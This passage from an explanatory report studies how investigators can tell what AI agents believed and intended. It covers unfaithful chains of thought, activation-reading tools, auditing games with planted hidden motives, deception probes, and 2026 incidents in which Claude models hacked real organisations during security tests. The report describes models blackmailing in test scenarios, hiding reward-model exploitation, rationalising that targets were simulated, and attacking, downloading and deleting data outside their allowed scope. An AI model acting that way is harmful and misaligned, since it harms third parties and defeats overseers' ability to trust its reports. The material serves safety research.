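4. Compare their outcomes with those of continuations from the original sentence.

The model may express the deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept deleting the idea and resampling until it stopped reappearing, and counted the attempts. Remarks about self-preservation took the fewest attempts, roughly one to four.

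To measure a sentence's effect, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)).

Here *x* runs over the possible outcomes, such as blackmail, whistleblowing or accepting replacement. The distribution *p* gives their probabilities after the idea is removed, and *q* gives them with the sentence present. If the sentence makes no difference, *D* is zero. For self-preservation remarks, *D* averaged about 0.001 to 0.003. No outcome's probability can change by more than √(*D*/2), so removing such a remark changed the chance of blackmail by at most about 4 percentage points on average. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the victim about his affair, had a larger effect.

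### How a sentence can be sincere and not be a cause

The experiment supports the conclusion that writing the remarks has little effect on the blackmail. Macar and colleagues go further, concluding that self-preservation does not seem to drive the blackmail in any meaningful way and that the remarks are more like rationalisations. But deleting a remark leaves the threat of replacement in the prompt, and the model could respond to that threat without writing about it. Similarly, someone who says "I'm hungry" on the way to the kitchen is giving their real reason for going, but would have gone without saying it.

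A tester therefore has to vary the sentence and the belief separately. For the agent that deleted the folder, the tester would resample without the sentence "These are only temporary files" in one set of runs, and in another set would give the agent clear evidence that the files are customer records.

| What the sentence was | Sentence removed | Agent learns that the files are records |
| --- | --- | --- |
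| A step the agent needed in order to decide | Deletes less often | Deletes less often |
| A sincere report of a belief that acted without it | Deletes as often | Deletes less often |
| A rationalisation | Deletes as often | Deletes as often |

In the middle row, the belief explains the deletion even though the sentence had no effect. A tester whose only test was to remove the sentence would have mistaken this case for a rationalisation.

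A chain of thought can also cause an answer without giving the real reason for it. For each of 40 questions on which a hint had swayed a small DeepSeek model, Macar and colleagues took a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model longer and longer portions of this reasoning. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence.

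They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. With a hint present, for example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often. Every sentence in such a chain of thought may look reasonable, so an investigator could read all of it without noticing anything wrong.

### The case for relying on the reasoning

These failures may be weak evidence about complicated misbehaviour. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it must do long calculations partly in writing. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that chains of thought had proved unreliable on tasks where the model did not need them, because it could reach an answer internally and then write a justification. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued the same year that reasoning text is informative when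 a task is too hard to do without it.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emmons and colleagues found perfect or nearly perfect detection when the model needed its chain of thought. It also cites Baker and colleagues (2025), whose monitors reliably caught cheating on coding tasks by reading models' reasoning.

An incomplete explanation can also be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's behaviour with and without that model's explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations removed between 11% and 36.5% of the prediction errors, depending on which model had written them. Chains of thought supported the same conclusion. The explanations are therefore worth reading, but they still need testing because most of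 the errors remained.

### Where the case breaks down

Bürger and colleagues found that reasoning can omit an influence even if the model needs it to reach the answer. They gave models patient records and asked for a diagnosis, then removed one item from the record and asked again, sampling the model many times in each condition. With *p*₁ as the rate of correct answers with the item and *p*₀ as the rate without it, at least

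*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁

of the correct answers in the first condition depended on the item. If the rate falls from 50% to 40% when the patient's sex is missing, for example, at least a fifth of the correct answers depended on it. This assumes that the item does not make the model worse at reaching the answer by other routes.

On a thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never used either item. In these cases, the model had a less than 1% chance of answering correctly without any reasoning, so the reasoning can't have been a justification for an answer it already had.

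The researchers then checked whether the items had influenced the reasoning or only the final answer. They let the model reason without an item, then added the item to the record once the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore come through the reasoning, although the reasoning did not show it.

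Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning will become a reliable way to monitor something when that thing takes many consecutive steps to work out. If they are right, a plan to steal a password and hide the theft would probably appear in the text, but a slight preference that decides a close choice might not. They tested harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so this remains a conjecture for dangerous behaviour in larger models. It is also a reason for caution before concluding that an agent lacked a belief because its reasoning doesn't mention it. Recognising a folder as temporary takes very little working out, so an agent may hold that belief without writing it down.

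Training can make a system's account of its reasoning less reliable. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than before.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Gema and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models left fewer decisions unstated when set to reason harder, but they found no such improvement between DeepSeek V4 Pro's two settings.

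Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helped another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, detect that an answer had been tailored to a user. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it read both the reasoning and the answer (guessing would score 0.5). The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 to its score when the cue was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool. A weaker model gained slightly more from the reasoning in both cases.

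So an admission in a chain of thought is worth investigating, and the text is still a good source of hypotheses. But the absence of any mention of a motive is weak evidence that the system didn't have it.

### Asking the model why it acted

A model's answer to "Why did you do that?" is hard to check because the true reason is usually unknown. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking a question with a measurable answer. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. It said that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". The model made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had misled it.

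A tester can then ask a model, in the same conversation, whether such a change would have altered its answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on many questions of this kind, and both became substantially better at answering new ones. But they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without access to the models' internal states.

The researchers tested directly for inside knowledge by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the training seems to have taught them facts about a model's behaviour that an outsider could learn just as well. Karvonen and colleagues describe earlier results on this question as mixed, and larger models might give different results.

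Open-ended explanations were less dependable. After training, the larger of the two models, Qwen3.5-397B, attributed its answers to a planted hint with 68% accuracy, up from 59%, compared with 64% for Opus. Training brought no such improvement in Qwen3-8B. On more varied behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak models predict what the explaining model would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

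Other experiments plant an internal state, so the tester knows what a correct report would be. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used steering to plant a concept in Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that a model can report on its own activations, but unreliably. Naming a planted concept is also easier than identifying which of many ordinary activations led to a deletion.

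An investigator should question a model more than once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that both a model's answers and its explanations can change between identical runs, so a single explanation is not definitive evidence. Claude's answers have also varied with the wording of the question and with promises of privacy. The investigator can also present another system's transcript to the model as its own. If the model explains that system's motives just as confidently, it is probably inferring motives from the text.

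As Haugh and colleagues argued, when a system reports its own reasons, engineers must verify the reports as well as the behaviour. They have to diagnose errors in the reports, predict when they will occur and decide how far to trust the reports. In a language-model agent, the same network usually produces both the behaviour and the reports. If it mistook customer records for temporary files when it deleted them, it may make the same mistake when it explains the deletion.

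## Describing internal states in words, and measuring how often the tools are wrong

A recording of an agent's activations is made as the agent acts, unlike its later explanation. A probe can search that recording only for facts the investigator has already thought of. Since 2025, researchers have built tools that describe activations in ordinary words and can reveal beliefs nobody thought to look for. Their descriptions also include made-up details, so an investigator needs to know how often the tools are wrong.

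### Three ways to put activations into words

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on questions with known answers. For some questions, the oracle had to infer an earlier instruction to the model, such as to bring up quantum mechanics, from activations recorded later in the conversation. For others, it had to predict the text before or after the point where the activations came from. They then tested an oracle on a model playing the word game Taboo, in which the model had to make the user guess "tree" without saying it. The oracle reported both the model's goal and the word.

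A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The second reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds, and the measure of success is

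share explained = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²).

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and *h̄* is the average of all activations. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. The finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit".

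The *template lens* scores words from a fixed list instead of writing sentences. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers run the model on these passages and average its activations at the stopping points. The direction for a word *w* is then

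*t*(*w*) = (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ (*μ*(*w*) − *μ*),

where *μ*(*w*) is the average for that word, *μ* is the average over all the words, Σ records how activations vary and *λ* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse discounts directions in which activations vary a great deal whatever word comes next. An activation with a high score for *w* resembles those that usually come just before *w*. On a transcript in which Claude blackmails someone, the top reading at one point was "blackmail". An earlier tool, limited to single *tokens* (words or pieces of words), could only produce "black".

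The method works only if the right word is on the list, and often it is missing. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports that a template lens with 12,800 concepts covered only 10.8% of the test items. Some words also score highly on many unrelated texts, so the researchers remove those words from the list.

### Which states a model can put into words

The template lens extends the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which measures how a small change in an activation affects the model's tendency to produce each token, now or later in the text. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gives one direction per token. The *J-space* is the set of states that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

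This small part of the activations has a large effect on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the animal. The word "spider" appears in the J-lens, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time.

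Other processing does not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space before it answered.

| Task | Is "Spanish" readable in the J-space? | Result after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Yes | "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
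| Continue the passage | Yes | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Still correct |

Sometimes the information is not in the J-space. When the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no number appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

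If the agent that deleted the folder classed the files as temporary in the same automatic way that the model broke its lines, that belief could have led to the deletion without entering the J-space, so a lens that shows nothing about temporary files is weak evidence that the agent lacked the belief. If the lens does show "temporary", the investigator still has to test whether the deletion depended on it, because "Spanish" was readable in all four tasks but mattered in only two. Questioning the agent may also put a belief into the J-space that was not there when it acted.

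An NLA may capture more than a lens, because it tries to rebuild the whole activation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some information can't be put into words. A model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave) may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. The J-lens also only approximates whatever the model uses. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that it will miss important things and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses.

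### Invented details and borrowed text

In the rhyming example, the NLA also reported the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. On a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool's claims about a text's theme are more reliable than its claims about details, and that claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

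This is not surprising, because training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, and a description that names the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty may help nearly as much as one with no errors. The tool's starting point is also a little worrying. Before the main training, it learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each of many texts.

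The claims that matter are about what the model believed, and nobody can check those by reading a text, as an investigator can with claims about the text itself.

A reading can also be correct but uninformative. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a confound called *text inversion*, in which the tool reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that. If the agent has just written that the files are temporary, a tool that reports that the agent believes this may only have reconstructed the sentence. With oracles, the question can also suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. They trained on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made the problem worse.

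Several controls help to expose these errors:

- Search the surrounding text for the reported idea, and give the reading little weight if the idea is already there.
- Check whether another language model reaches the same conclusion from the transcript alone.
- Run the tool several times on the same activation. In its study of Claude's 2026 security incidents, Anthropic counted certain readings only if they appeared in at least three of five runs.
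- Run the tool on similar passages where the state should be absent.
- Change what the model is likely to believe, and check that the reading changes with it.

The fourth control can shrink a finding considerably. In the same study, words such as "probably" appeared in the template lens at 11.6% of positions in the suspect sentences and 8.2% of positions in matched sentences, a difference of 3.4 percentage points.

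Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the last control to test whether NLAs can detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. They rewrote test questions to look like messages from real users, turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone who had just run the experiment. Across eleven sets of tests, readings of suspicion fell or stayed the same, although several differences were within the margin of error. Steering the model towards or away from this suspicion also moved the readings in the expected direction. However, on a blackmail test, the NLAs reported suspicion less often than the model voiced it, and their descriptions did not mention testing even right next to a written remark about it.

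None of these controls shows that the state affected what the model did. To test this, a tester can edit the description, use the second copy to turn the original and edited versions into activations, and add the difference to the model's own activations. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, because the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

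The oracle lens, a relative of the template lens, is meant to reduce false descriptions. Like an NLA, it has one model write phrases and another turn them back into activations, but the researchers train the second model first and then freeze it, so the two can't learn together to rely on false phrases. The researchers suspect that this makes the oracle lens invent less than an NLA does. However, it captures much less of the activation.

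### Planting the answer

Researchers can measure how often a tool is right about a model's beliefs or goals by running an *auditing game*, in which they train a secret into a model and give the model to investigators who don't know the secret.

In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude a single hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on most of these biases and to conceal this. The investigators had to discover that the model was exploiting what it believed were flaws in its scoring. Three of the four teams succeeded, all of which could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model.

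In practice, the training data may not contain an incriminating document. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had a Claude agent play a version of the same game without access to the data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA usually failed, finding the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without one found it in under 3%, even with other tools for reading activations.

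The setting also favoured the NLA in two ways. First, the researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant state. An NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and someone investigating an ordinary model would not know which layer to choose. Second, the NLA began as a copy of the suspect model, so its own weights contained traces of the invented study. When it wrote about known biases of reward models, it may have drawn on those traces as well as on the activation. This would matter to an investigator who wants to know whether the motive was active when the model chose a particular action, but not to an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has a hidden motive.

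Unexpectedly, agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. Agents with access to all the data mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause. Those with only the early data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and the NLA gave them no advantage. So a success rate in an auditing game depends on the investigator's habits as well as the tool.

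A single game is also weak evidence about other secrets. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. None of the models reveals its hidden behaviour when asked directly. When an automated investigator tried different sets of tools on them, the most effective tools used other language models to write many varied prompts for the model being tested, rather than reading its activations.

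### Are planted goals easier to find?

A planted goal may leave stronger traces than one that arises in ordinary training. Developers plant a goal through a burst of training on one theme, whereas a goal that a model picks up by itself might come from millions of examples that each contribute slightly. If so, success rates on planted goals overstate how well the tools work on goals that nobody planted.

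AuditBench gives this objection some support, because success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and further training against confessing made the task harder. The results may therefore not carry over to goals that no one planted. Those goals could also be easier to detect, because researchers train the test models to hide the planted behaviour, and a goal that arose by accident might come with no such training.

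Planted-answer tests are probably most useful for ruling tools out. A tool that can't find a deliberately planted goal is unlikely to find a subtler one, but finding the planted goal shows only that the tool can pass an easy, or at least artificial, test.

Planted answers also measure only how often a tool misses something real, not how often it reports something that isn't there. A tool that flagged every model as having a hidden motive would find all the real ones, so testers also need models and runs in which there is nothing to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something like this for models' suspicion of being tested. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions (4%), and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. With only 50 sessions, the true flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

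### How well probes detect deception

NLAs write about 500 tokens for each activation they describe, which makes them impractical for reading every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes use far less computation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), one probe for high-stakes conversations rivalled monitors built from language models while using up to a million times less. A developer who wants to check every run would therefore probably start with a probe.

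Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, built the best-known probes for this purpose in 2025. They trained several types on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on kinds of deception absent from the training examples, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. A simple linear probe did best at separating deceptive answers from unrelated conversations. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

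Those figures are impressive, but ordinary chats are an easy comparison because the probe could score well by detecting the topic. Honest answers about the same trades are a harder and more relevant comparison. The tester also has to show that the false answers are lies and not mistakes, which requires knowing what the model believed. This is easier if the tester plants a secret or gives the model the truth earlier in the conversation.

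Another kind of detector, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks activations down into many recurring patterns, called features, which people or other models then label. These labels can be misleading. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labelled "deception" failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. Either the labels were wrong, or the lying arose from a combination of patterns that no single feature captured. The same study found some features that distinguished responses to insider-trading prompts, so the method may still be useful, but an investigator should test a feature on known lies before relying on its label.

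### How many flags are right

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 runs of an agent, and in 20 of them the agent knew it was deleting customer records. The developer's tool catches 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Runs | Flagged by the tool | Also flagged by a second, independent test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
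| Agent knew | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Agent did not know | 9,980 | about 200 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | | about 8% | about 80% |

In general, if *b* is the share of runs that contain the state, *c* the share of those that the tool catches and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on *f*, the true rate of false alarms. If *f* were 0.5%, about 26% of the flags would be right, but if it were 14%, only about 1% would be. After a test on 50 clean sessions, the NLA's true rate could still be anywhere in that range, so a developer who plans to search thousands of runs needs to test the tool on thousands of clean ones first.

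The last column of the table assumes a second test that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes on different runs. Adding it raises the share of correct flags from 8% to 80% but causes about two more missed cases. If the second test instead repeated half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both respond to any mention of customer records, about 102 false flags would remain instead of 4, and only 14% of flags would be correct.

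Two tools that read the same activations may well share errors like this. Anthropic treats agreement between NLAs and the template lens as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in a model's activations. That seems reasonable, but a concept can be present because the model believes it, doubts it or has just read about it. Changing the evidence the agent sees and rerunning the agent would be a better second test, because it fails in different ways.

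A flag is more likely to be correct when someone is investigating a single incident than when they are searching 10,000 runs. If other evidence already makes it 30% likely that the agent knew what it was deleting, one flag from the same tool raises that probability to about 95%. This holds only if the investigator chose a single reading in advance. If they instead look through 100 readings for anything suspicious, and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one false alarm even if the agent knew nothing.

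## What AI agents believed and intended in the 2026 security incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to be working in sealed simulations and were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic then spent weeks trying to determine whether the models knew they were on the internet. This is probably the most thorough published investigation of an agent's beliefs.

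Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

### The July claim and its withdrawal

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) stated that Claude had at first believed everything it encountered was part of the simulation. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and called the models' belief arguably reasonable. Its main evidence was that the models regularly described the internet as simulated in their chains of thought.

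In September, Anthropic withdrew this account. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said about them. After more experiments, it attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to finish a task even when this could do harm. The company also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

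| Model | What it said it was dealing with | What it did | How the run ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 real machines installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet | Broke into an outside organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
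| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Entered an outsider's system and read one person's personal information | Its token budget ran out |

(Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. The table describes the most aggressive.)

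### Mythos 5 and the evidence in front of it

Mythos 5 noticed signs that the internet was real. Early in the run, it remarked that the bot protection on a registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI, the public registry for Python software, would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided, fairly confidently, that it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic's July account, its reasons were that it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, which were in fact genuine, and that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

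To test whether Mythos 5 could interpret such evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a separate instance of the model, without the preceding text, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning described the evidence as real in about 1% of actions and simulated in 72%, and did not address the question in the other 27%. The direct question explains why the separate instances always gave an answer, but not why the acting model's reasoning nearly always described the evidence as simulated when it addressed the question.

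Some of that difference could be reasonable, because the acting model had read a prompt that said there was no internet access. Suppose the prompt made the model 99% sure it was in a simulation, and a typical output was four times as likely to appear if the internet was real as if it was simulated. One output should raise the model's estimate that the internet was real from 1% to only about 4%. But five independent outputs should raise it to about 91%, and Mythos 5 saw hundreds of outputs.

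This calculation is valid only if the outputs were independent. A simulation good enough to fake one website might fake them all, so each further website would add little evidence. Security exercises often include realistic details, as the July post pointed out, but Mythos 5 would have needed to expect a single exercise to simulate working payment processors, email providers and security companies. The 79% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If separate instances often mistook simulated outputs for real ones, their judgement here would be weaker evidence.

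Another explanation is that the model had learned a habit of assuming its environment was simulated. Many of Claude's training environments are simulated, and Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its environment was simulated, which was true in those cases. If the habit applied everywhere, it would also have affected the separate instances, which mostly answered "real". But the model might still show the habit only in the middle of an exercise.

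### Questioning Mythos 5

The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

| Point in the run | Answers that acknowledged possible real-world impact |
| --- | --- |
| Shortly after it committed to publishing the package | Up to about 88% |
| About 100 actions later | About 60% |
| About 180 actions after committing | About 15% |
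| When it published the package | Near zero |
| Late in the run | About 40%, then about 30% |

If these answers are honest, Mythos 5 recognised the risk when it chose its plan but no longer did when it carried the plan out, so a single verdict on what it believed would be misleading. The last rise came just after a *compaction*, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long session with a summary. This suggests that the model's view of its situation depended on the accumulated text as well as on the evidence.

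The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic infers that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. But promising privacy also suggests to the model that it has something to confess. The researchers could test this by asking the same question, with the same promise, in an exercise that really was simulated. If the admissions doubled there too, the promise was prompting them rather than revealing concerns the model had withheld.

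When Mythos 5 acknowledged some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it changed its answer and claimed that its environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or scaled back. In one exchange it first gave a 5% probability that its target was real, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although the follow-up question contained no new evidence about the target. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report. The model may also have had no settled estimate and produced a new number each time.

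Even the lower figure may have been too high to justify continuing. If breaking into a real company is 100 times as bad as capturing the flag is good, the model should proceed only when it puts the chance that the target is real below about 1%.

### Changing what Mythos 5 saw

The researchers then edited the transcript to add signs that the systems were real or simulated, such as genuine or fake certificate details. They reran the model from two points, one where it was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to its plan.

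At the second point, signs that the situation was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took the action in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. At the earlier point, it acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of replays, and the evidence had no clear effect. In one replay, it wrote that the registry looked real or was "a very complete simulation" and that it was "proceeding regardless". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues had also found, in their own investigation of Mythos 5, that its statements changed but its actions did not.

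The model's behavior suggests that it did not much care whether the target was real, though it may instead have mentioned the possibility without taking it seriously. When the researchers ended the edited replays by asking whether its actions might affect real people or systems, only 17% of answers acknowledged that they might, compared with 10% without the added evidence. These figures combine both starting points and have wide margins of error. The edits may therefore have changed what Mythos 5 remarked on much more than what it believed, and a model that still believed it was in a simulation would carry on.

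Mythos 5's behaviour did change after a more explicit edit, in which the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

This counts against the idea that the model had known all along, because telling someone what they already know should not change what they do. But the line may have removed an excuse instead of supplying information. A model determined to finish might need to tell itself that the target was simulated, and after reading the line it no longer could. The model may also have suspected that someone was watching, because ordinary servers do not carry a line saying they are not replicas.

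A side bet might help separate these readings. Before the model sees the line, the tester could let it bet part of its remaining budget on whether the host is real, and make clear that its answer will not affect the exercise. A model that knew the host was real should bet that it is.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder, and it never stopped without one. The reminder was still in its context after those three turns, so ignorance of the rule does not explain why it continued. Its recent actions seem to have influenced it more than the rule did.

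### Signs of doubt in Mythos 5's activations

Tools that put activations into words gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. In 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. In 44 of these (19%), a natural language autoencoder (NLA) described something as real, although the surrounding text did not. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout, while the NLA description was that a real checkout page had loaded.

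"Real" could mean here that the proper page had appeared instead of an error, which would also happen in a good simulation. The researchers could check this by running the tool on exercises that were in fact sealed. If about 19% of actions in those exercises also produced descriptions containing "real", the 44 readings would show nothing about doubt.

The NLA also found repeated signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 denied doing harm. It described the model in one case as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic says the tool may only have been describing the model's text, which did argue that its surroundings were simulated. The company treats all of this evidence as inconclusive on its own.

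### Which fault was it?

Each of the four labels for a harmful action has something in its favour.

| Reading of Mythos 5 | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake | The prompt said there was no internet access | Hundreds of outputs pointed the other way |
| Negligence | It never systematically tested whether the internet was real | It often acknowledged possible harm when it committed to the plan |
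| Recklessness | It went ahead after saying that the target might be real | Its answers denied any risk by the time it published the package |
| Knowing violation | It admitted more in private, and its activations hinted at doubt | It mostly stood down when told plainly that the target was real |

Of the two terms Anthropic uses, recklessness fits Mythos 5's choice of plan, and negligence probably fits the later part of the run better. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning, so a knowing violation remains possible but unproven.

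### The research model that checked and got it wrong

The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but behaved differently. When its assigned target shut down after 24 hours, the model searched for it and reached the public internet. It then tested at length whether that internet was real. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast, and a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing. The model concluded that it was in a replica and that the machines around its target belonged to other competitors in the exercise.

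Separate instances judged 66% of this evidence to be real, while the acting model called 31% of it real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a fluke. When asked afterwards whether it had been biased, the model always at least partly agreed, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and decided that the environment was real. However, the question described the bias before asking about it, so the model's agreement is weaker evidence that it had been biased.

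In replays of this incident that started from the moment the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This weakens the July post's reassuring interpretation of how the incident ended. In the original run, the model had stopped of its own accord after recognising the company, and it was the newest of the three models, which fitted the hope that more advanced models would behave better.

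The agent's chance of stopping during a longer run depends on how its decisions are related. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

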